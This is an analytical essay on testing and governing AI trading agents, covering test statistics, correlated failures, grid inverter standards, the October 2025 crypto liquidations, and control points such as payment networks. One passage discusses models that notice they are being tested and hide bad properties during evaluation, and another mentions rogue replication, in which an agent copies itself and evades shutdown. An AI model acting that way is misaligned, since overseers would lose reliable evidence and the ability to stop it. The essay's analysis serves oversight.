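In an annual stress test, a firm must check whether its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This would catch a monitoring screen that falls behind when volume rises, as Knight's did, but it does not show how the agent would trade on a day when everybody else is selling.

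After testing, the firm must begin live trading cautiously, with preset limits on factors such as the number of securities, the size of orders and the number of venues. This may be the most useful duty for an opaque agent, because live trading is the only fully realistic test and low limits keep any losses small.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The usual upper limit for *p*, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

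*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An agent that passes 3,000 trials without a failure may therefore still fail up to 0.1% of the time. At 1,000 actions a second, that is one failure a second. If each failure costs $200, the firm could lose about $4.7 million in a trading day of six and a half hours, and this would still be consistent with the agent's test record. The true failure rate may be zero, but the test can't show that.

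More trials lower the limit, and fast agents complete them quickly. To bring the limit down to one failure per trading day, or 23.4 million actions, the agent needs about 70 million trials without a failure, which takes three trading days at full speed. A slow agent also needs three days, because it needs fewer trials but takes longer over each. To rule out more than one failure a year, a firm needs to run the agent for three years without a failure, or run about 150 copies for a week without one.

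This arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes the trials resemble the conditions in which the agent will work. Testing an agent on millions of calm afternoons shows almost nothing about how it will behave in a crash, and a thousand actions during one crash are closer to one trial than to a thousand. An agent that behaved well in replays of all 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 fell 7% or more could still fail on up to 17% of such days. Simulated crashes would add trials, but only of the kinds of crash that somebody has imagined. The count also starts again whenever the firm retrains the agent, so an agent that learns every night never builds up a long record.

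An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, with software that recognized the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models can notice a test without being programmed to. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. *Position* (2026), a paper about what behavioural tests can verify, concludes that a model that suppresses a bad property during an evaluation can leave the same record as a model without it. In that case, the 3/*n* limit describes only how the model behaves in tests.

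A firm's own controls can spoil the evidence too, as TradeGauntlet's checks did by rejecting bad orders before any detector saw them.

### Why single-agent tests do not certify a population

Even a perfect test of one agent can't show whether it is safe alongside others. In the loop-gain example, a laboratory could measure how much one fund adds to the gain, but it couldn't determine whether that amount was acceptable without knowing how many such funds there were. Each fund has to stay below 0.01 to keep the total under 1 if there are 100 of them, and below 0.005 if there are 200. An agent that passed in January could become dangerous by June without changing, because more firms had bought similar ones.

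Testing every mixture is hopeless. Fifty kinds of agent can form 1,225 pairs, which is manageable, but over a quadrillion different groups.

Agents that share a model can also fail together. Suppose 100 agents each act once per round and fail once in 1,000 actions. If their failures are independent, one agent fails in roughly every tenth round, and a market absorbs that easily. If they all run the same model and misread the same input, all 100 fail together once in 1,000 rounds on average. A test of one agent gives the same result in both cases, which is why the evidence of correlated behaviour among language models matters so much for testing.

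The fake-headline crashes in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* illustrate what testing a single agent can miss. In such a test, the same sale would look like just a bad trade. Unlike a single-agent test, the simulation could also test the market's defences, and the limit up-limit down pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline.

Central banks are starting to build such tests. The Bank of England and its partners are working on herding simulations as part of *Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements. The project puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with asset managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. According to the project's poster, it also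 aims to examine whether the agents amplify stress and explore what might change their behaviour. The partners plan a proof of concept and a report, and in June 2026 they listed the work as ongoing.

This is the right kind of test, but Logos studies portfolio managers, who decide far more slowly than a trading engine. It also seems to be a research tool rather than a test for licensing agents. A simulated population is only as good as the assumptions about which agents are in the market, and the central banks don't have the firms' real agents.

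Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose doing much of the testing and inspection during deployment instead of before it. They argue that validating an agent once cannot work if it keeps learning and reacts to others. In their design, small control modules sit beside each model and act within milliseconds, firms collect the modules' data, and regulators run their own agents to look for dangerous patterns across firms. Independent auditors check the rest. The regulators' agents would cover activity that no single firm can see, but they would have to recognize which patterns are dangerous, and nobody has much experience with that yet.

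### Solar inverters

Electricity grid operators faced a similar problem with solar power. A solar inverter's behaviour depends on software that its manufacturer keeps secret, and a large grid has thousands of inverters, which all react to the same voltage within milliseconds.

On 16 August 2016, smoke and heat from the Blue Cut fire repeatedly caused short circuits on power lines in the Cajon Pass in southern California. One, just before noon, lasted less than a twentieth of a second, and the grid's protective equipment cleared it normally. But the region lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The solar plants' inverters had reacted to the fault, although it had not cut off any of the plants.

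The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, traced about 700 megawatts of the loss to a measurement error. An inverter can calculate the grid's frequency by timing the voltage wave. At 60 hertz, one cycle takes 16.7 milliseconds. A short circuit can shift the wave, and if the shift delays the end of a cycle by 1 millisecond, the cycle appears to take 17.7 milliseconds, which corresponds to 56.6 hertz. Many of the inverters were set to switch off immediately below 57 hertz, but the real frequency never fell below 59.8 hertz. Much of the remaining loss came from inverters that paused, as designed, because the voltage had dipped.

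Each inverter followed a sensible rule for protecting itself, and no test of one inverter on a clean, steady wave would have found anything wrong. Once people understood the cause, the manufacturer made a simple fix by adding a delay before an inverter acted on a strange frequency reading. When another fire, Canyon 2, caused faults in October 2017, NERC found no false frequency trips. The grid still lost about 900 megawatts of solar power, partly because inverters switched off in response to very short voltage spikes.

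Fixing one fault at a time was not enough, and the standards that followed are broader. IEEE 2800, which an engineers' association published in 2022, prescribes how large solar, wind and battery plants must behave during a disturbance, whatever software they run. For example, a plant must stay connected when the wave jumps by up to 25 degrees (about 1.2 milliseconds), a rule that would have covered the case above. The standard also requires plant owners to supply models for grid operators' simulations and to record measurements at the plant. In October 2023 the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to write compulsory standards on the same subjects.

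Combining simulation with measurement works well for opaque equipment. Manufacturers can protect their secrets by supplying each model as a sealed program that runs but can't easily be read. The operator connects many sealed models in one simulation and looks for joint failures. Measurements from a real disturbance then show whether the models were right. Without that check, the operator has little more than the supplier's word. The models have often been wrong. After a fault near Odessa, Texas, in June 2022, the grid lost about 1,700 megawatts of solar power, and NERC again complained of poor models.

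Financial regulators could use this method too. If trading firms submitted sealed copies of their agents, the regulator could run them together in a simulated crash without reading any source code, which would answer part of the objection to Regulation AT. Firms would still worry, with some reason, because anyone who can run a sealed agent thousands of times can learn a good deal about its strategy. Inverters are also easier to test than trading agents. An inverter obeys known physics and is not designed to outcompete other inverters, and everyone agrees that it should stay connected. It is much harder to specify what a trading agent should do when prices collapse, because forcing it to keep buying could bankrupt its owner.

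### Annual audits

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI models, starting in 2028.

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a second during trading hours takes nearly 6 billion in the year between two audits, and its supplier may replace the underlying model several times in that period. The law also covers the developer but not the firms that build agents on its models, so it would normally not apply to a trading firm's own network.

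Audits are better suited to checking whether a company does what it has promised than to explaining why a large model acts as it does. Mahale observes that an audit is worth paying for because two auditors would reach the same conclusion, and nobody can yet meet that standard when explaining a large model's actions. Two auditors should easily agree on whether the developer ran the tests it described, kept the failures in the record and repeated the tests after the last update. For a trading agent, they could send a test order above the agent's position cap and see whether the software rejects it.

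## Agents with no shared venue

A pre-action check works on an exchange because every order has to pass through software that can reject it, and the broker or exchange running that software has the right to refuse orders. Rate limits, circuit breakers and identity requirements depend on the same two conditions. A rate limit slows an agent only if the agent has no other route for its messages, a trading pause stops the selling of a share only if it applies everywhere the share trades, and an identity requirement has an effect only if someone rejects actions that lack an identifier.

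Many AI agents work where these conditions don't hold. Suppose a company's purchasing agent finds a supplier's agent through a web search, agrees a price by e-mail and pays by bank transfer. The e-mail provider could block the messages but doesn't know what they are for. The bank could refuse the payment, but by then the deal may be binding. Nobody can watch the whole transaction and stop it.

### Three tiers of governance

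Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute sort deployments of AI agents into three tiers, according to the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Example | Who can refuse an action | Instruments that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | Agents that handle a company's own IT requests | The company | All of them |
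| Federated governance: several organisations accept shared rules | Pricing agents in an online marketplace | Each company for its own agents, the marketplace for whatever passes between them | All of them, if the shared rules provide for them |
| Open environments: no common authority | An agent that deals with strangers' agents on the web | Each company, for its own agents and for the offers they receive | Limits, kill switches, records and tests for the company's own agents |

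A company can leave singular governance without noticing. If it builds a customer-service agent for people, and customers start sending their own agents to it, its agent is dealing with software the company doesn't control.

Stock exchanges are a strict form of federated governance. Shared rules can require precautions that firms have little reason to take alone. For example, firms profit when their pricing agents collude, so few would look for collusion unless the marketplace required it. A firm also can't inspect another firm's agents or reverse a completed deal by itself.

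Reid and colleagues advise companies in open environments to treat every stranger's agent as untrustworthy. A company can restrict its own agent to a narrow task, or let it deal more freely with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. It can also cap its agent's spending and rate of actions. These caps protect other people from the company's agent, but a thousand agents belonging to somebody else could still harm the company.

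Even counting the people behind a group of agents is hard. Security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per owner on average. A rate limit on each agent would therefore hardly restrain its owner.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges are an example of well-controlled venues with no common authority. Each exchange can stop trading on its own system, but nobody can stop trading on all of them.

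Much crypto trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader with $10,000 can use them to bet $100,000 on bitcoin, and a 10% fall wipes out the stake. The exchange's software tries to liquidate, or sell, the position before that happens. The sale lowers the price and can trigger more liquidations, as in the loop-gain model.

On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Markets were already nervous because China had tightened its controls on rare-earth exports the day before, according to Ved's *The Great De-Leveraging*. *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds*, from the crypto data company Amberdata, dates the start of the cascade of liquidations to 20:50 UTC, after US stock exchanges had closed for the weekend. Over the next 40 minutes, crypto exchanges liquidated $6.93 billion of positions, including $3.2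 billion in the single minute at 21:15.

Amberdata counted $9.89 billion in liquidated positions by 3 a.m., while FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) puts the total at more than $19 billion in roughly a day. The counts probably cover different exchanges and periods. Both measure the size of the positions, so traders lost less than these totals.

No automatic halt interrupted the selling. FTI Consulting found that the number of bitcoin orders near the current price fell by more than 90% on key exchanges. In the loop-gain model, losing 90% of the bids makes each sale move the price ten times as far, which multiplies the gain by ten.

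The best measurement of the actual gain comes from Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced trade. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, estimated that the gain there never rose above about 0.2. One reason was that a backstop took over failing positions without selling them through the order book. In Hyperliquid's worst minute, the backstop absorbed $576 million of $641 million in forced sales.

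The whole market could have been unstable despite a gain of 0.2 on one exchange, because traders quickly carry a price fall from one exchange to the next. Suppose there are six equal exchanges, and each dollar of forced selling on one triggers 20 cents more there and 20 cents on each of the other five. The gain measured within each exchange would be 0.2, but the gain for the whole market would be 1.2, enough for a crash. Garcia Seuma did not measure the feedback between exchanges, so the actual gain for the whole market is unknown.

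#### Automatic deleveraging

Several major exchanges also used automatic deleveraging, a last resort for when liquidation fails. The exchange closes the positions of solvent traders on the other side of the market, at prices that keep the exchange itself solvent (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026, *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*).

Suppose Ann bets $100,000 on a rise in bitcoin with $10,000 of her own money, and the price falls 15% before the exchange can sell her position. Selling it now would leave a $5,000 debt. The exchange instead picks Ben, who has bet $100,000 on a fall, and closes both positions at the price where Ann's stake reached zero. The exchange loses nothing, and Ben makes $10,000 rather than $15,000.

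*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains why exchanges do this by a fixed rule. When traders hold their own crypto assets, an exchange often can't recover a debt later, so it must cover the shortfall at once.

But Ben may have made his bet to protect $100,000 of bitcoin he owned. His bitcoin is now worth $85,000 and is unprotected, so another 10% fall would cost him $8,500. He might sell it or make a new bet on another exchange, and either would push the price down further. Automatic deleveraging therefore protects one exchange quickly, whatever caused the loss, but it can move the selling to other exchanges.

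How an exchange chooses Ben also matters. Most exchanges rank accounts by percentage profit multiplied by leverage (the size of a position relative to the trader's own money) and start with the highest. Campbell and colleagues show that traders can game this ranking by splitting their holdings among several accounts. They propose reducing the most leveraged positions first, until those accounts have equal leverage. On Hyperliquid's October data, this method left the exchange with less risk of further losses.

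An exchange with more discretion can damage its reputation more. When nickel prices soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades already made. According to Campbell and colleagues, it faced legal challenges and a lasting loss of market confidence.

#### Disputed causes

The exchanges still disagreed about the causes months later. *What Is October 10th?*, written by Loke for the crypto data site CoinGecko, summarizes the dispute. Star Xu, who runs the exchange OKX, blamed a promotion by Binance, the largest exchange. Binance had offered 12% a year on USDe, a crypto token meant to be worth one dollar, and accepted it as collateral for loans. Traders borrowed against their USDe to buy more of it. Someone with $100 could borrow $200, hold $300 of USDe and earn 36% a year on the original $100, before borrowing costs. When USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance,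 that holding was worth $195, less than the $200 debt.

Binance replied that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before USDe lost its value, and blamed the tariff news, high leverage and a lack of buyers. Both companies have an interest in the answer, but the timing supports Binance on the main point. Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* puts the start of USDe's fall between 21:20 and 21:42, after the minute Amberdata identifies as the worst, so the fall can't have caused what happened in that minute.

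Binance probably made the later damage worse by valuing collateral at the prices on its own market, even though USDe stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. FTI Consulting concludes that this pushed thousands of accounts into liquidation and that some of their positions could have survived under prices taken from several exchanges. Binance offered around $600 million in compensation, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

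Loke reports that a former CFTC official called for an investigation like the one into the Flash Crash. This investigation would be harder because no single regulator can demand records from every crypto exchange.

### Control points on the open internet

Agents on the open internet still depend on companies for models, computers, money and access to customers, and any of these companies could refuse to serve them. The speeds below are rough estimates.

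| Control point | What the company can observe | How fast it can refuse | Openly released models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Text and files that the agent sends to the model, and the replies | At the agent's next call to the model, often within seconds | Out of reach on other people's computers |
| Cloud host | Computer use, network traffic and the customer's account, but often not the content | Seconds after somebody decides | Within reach on the host's computers |
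| Payment network | Payer, payee, amount and time | Usually within seconds, before approving a payment | Within reach if the agent pays through the network |
| Large platform | Activity on its own service | Milliseconds, if the check is automatic | Within reach on the platform |

#### Model providers

A model provider has the best chance of noticing a harmful plan before the agent acts, but only if it reads its customers' confidential work. The provider can refuse the next request but can't stop a trading program that the agent has already written and started.

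Cutting off a model works better against faults than against deliberate misuse. A company whose agent is malfunctioning will usually welcome the interruption, but a fraudster can switch to a model whose weights anyone can download. Letting providers cut off agents also gives a few companies power over their rivals. A provider that sells its own shopping agent might be tempted to use safety as a pretext for refusing to serve a competitor's agent.

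#### Cloud hosts

Cloud hosts can stop an agent even if it runs on an openly released model. This would matter most for what Reid and colleagues call rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computers to run on and evades attempts to shut it down. A host could close the accounts that run the copies, but copies on private computers or on other hosts would keep running.

Closing an account is also a crude control. If a hospital's agent misbehaves, closing the hospital's account could shut down its appointment system too. To stop only the agent, the host might have to inspect private data, and it would need enough staff to investigate before acting. Small hosts may not have the staff, so a strict duty to monitor agents would favour the largest companies.

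#### Payment networks

Payment networks come closest to a broker's pre-trade check. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets shops and banks recognize when an agent has made a purchase, according to Reid and colleagues. A bank could use this signal to limit agents to $500 a day on each card, and the limit would work whatever model an agent used.

Regulating agents through card networks would do nothing about an agent that deletes files, harasses people or pays in crypto. Banks would also learn more about how their customers use agents. Since there are few large card networks, an agent that they refuse may have no practical way to buy anything. An appeals process would be worth having before networks start to refuse agents on safety grounds.

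#### Large platforms

A large platform can use most of an exchange's instruments on its own service. Its main difficulty is recognizing agents, which increasingly pass the tests meant to keep them out. Asking every user for identity documents would help, but people could no longer use the platform anonymously.

Each platform also counts only the activity on its own service, just as an exchange sees only part of a client's position. Sharing the counts would reveal an agent active on many platforms, but it would further reduce privacy. A platform with its own agent would also have a commercial reason to exclude other agents.

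Payment limits seem the best place to start, because banks already refuse some payments and the limits don't require anyone to read an agent's messages. But an agent can avoid all four control points if it runs an openly released model on a home computer, works on small websites and pays nobody.

### Closed and open agent economies

Tomašev and colleagues prefer building a venue to searching for control points. The agent economies they propose would be separate from the open internet and the financial system. Agents would get outside data through approved connections, and people would check actions such as payments before they took effect outside. To enter, an agent would have to meet safety standards and have an owner with a verified legal identity.

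A shared market would appeal to regulators because it would give them a place to apply all the controls that work on opaque agents. Tomašev and colleagues argue that many agents in a well-designed market could be easier to govern than one very capable system whose workings are hidden.

They also acknowledge the drawbacks. An agent economy is valuable because it affects the outside world, but every connection to that world is also a way for harm to reach it. Human checks may not keep up with a large number of agents. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut careful ones. And whoever gained control of the central systems could disable the safeguards or use them against others.

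Open networks avoid concentrating power in one operator. Anyone can offer an agent without asking permission, and no single operator's failure stops everyone. E-mail has worked like this for decades, with each receiving server deciding what to reject. The law can hold principals responsible for what their agents do, which gives principals a reason to test and limit their agents without a central authority approving each one.

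This works only if an injured party can find the principal. Reid and colleagues note that agents people host themselves have no obvious issuer of credentials. As a model for the service these agents lack, they point to Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free security certificates to websites. Its success suggests that a shared service can spread without being mandatory. But even if every principal could be identified, it would still be unclear who should pay when a hundred agents, each acting sensibly, cause a crash together.

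The case for closed systems is strongest where harm spreads quickly and is hard to reverse, as in trading or running an electricity grid. For comparing prices or booking restaurants, restricting entry seems to do more harm than good. An agent could do those tasks on the open internet and enter a controlled market only to make large or risky transactions. That would leave far fewer actions for people to check.

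### Moving abroad and coordinating halts

Strict rules in one country may send agents to another. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements to prevent safe havens, but leave open whether agent markets should be national or cross-border. Moving an agent can be as simple as copying its files to a foreign server, which might take minutes.

An agent's principal is usually harder to move than the agent itself. A company has staff, bank accounts and customers, so rules for the banks and platforms that serve a country's residents are harder to escape than rules about where software runs. These rules have less effect on someone who trades in crypto and never needs a bank.

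An emergency halt is harder because operators in several countries must cooperate within seconds. They would first have to agree on what to measure. On 10 October, a circuit breaker based on the price of USDe on Binance would have tripped, while similar breakers on other exchanges would not have.

Each exchange also has a reason to wait for the others before halting trading. During the October crash, the crypto exchange dYdX was offline for eight hours and another, Lighter, for four and a half, according to Loke. Traders who can't reach an exchange can't add collateral or close positions there, even as prices move elsewhere. A deliberate halt on one exchange would cause some of the same problems and send customers to its rivals.

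Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to plan joint halts of AI agents. They also found it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a joint halt. An operator that stopped thousands of other companies' agents because of a false alarm could face claims in many countries.

Operators can't settle such questions during a crash. Waiting for a conference call delayed the halt in US futures by about a minute in March 2020, even though the threshold was already agreed. In October 2025, a minute's delay at the worst moment would have let through $3.2 billion of liquidations.

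A better design would have each exchange's software calculate the same average price across exchanges and pause trading automatically when it fell too far, so the exchanges wouldn't need to coordinate by telephone. An exchange that stayed out would weaken this design, because people desperate to sell would go there during the pause and push its price down further. Regulators could discourage this by barring the banks and brokers they supervise from dealing with such an exchange. That could take years to negotiate, but they could do it before the next crash.
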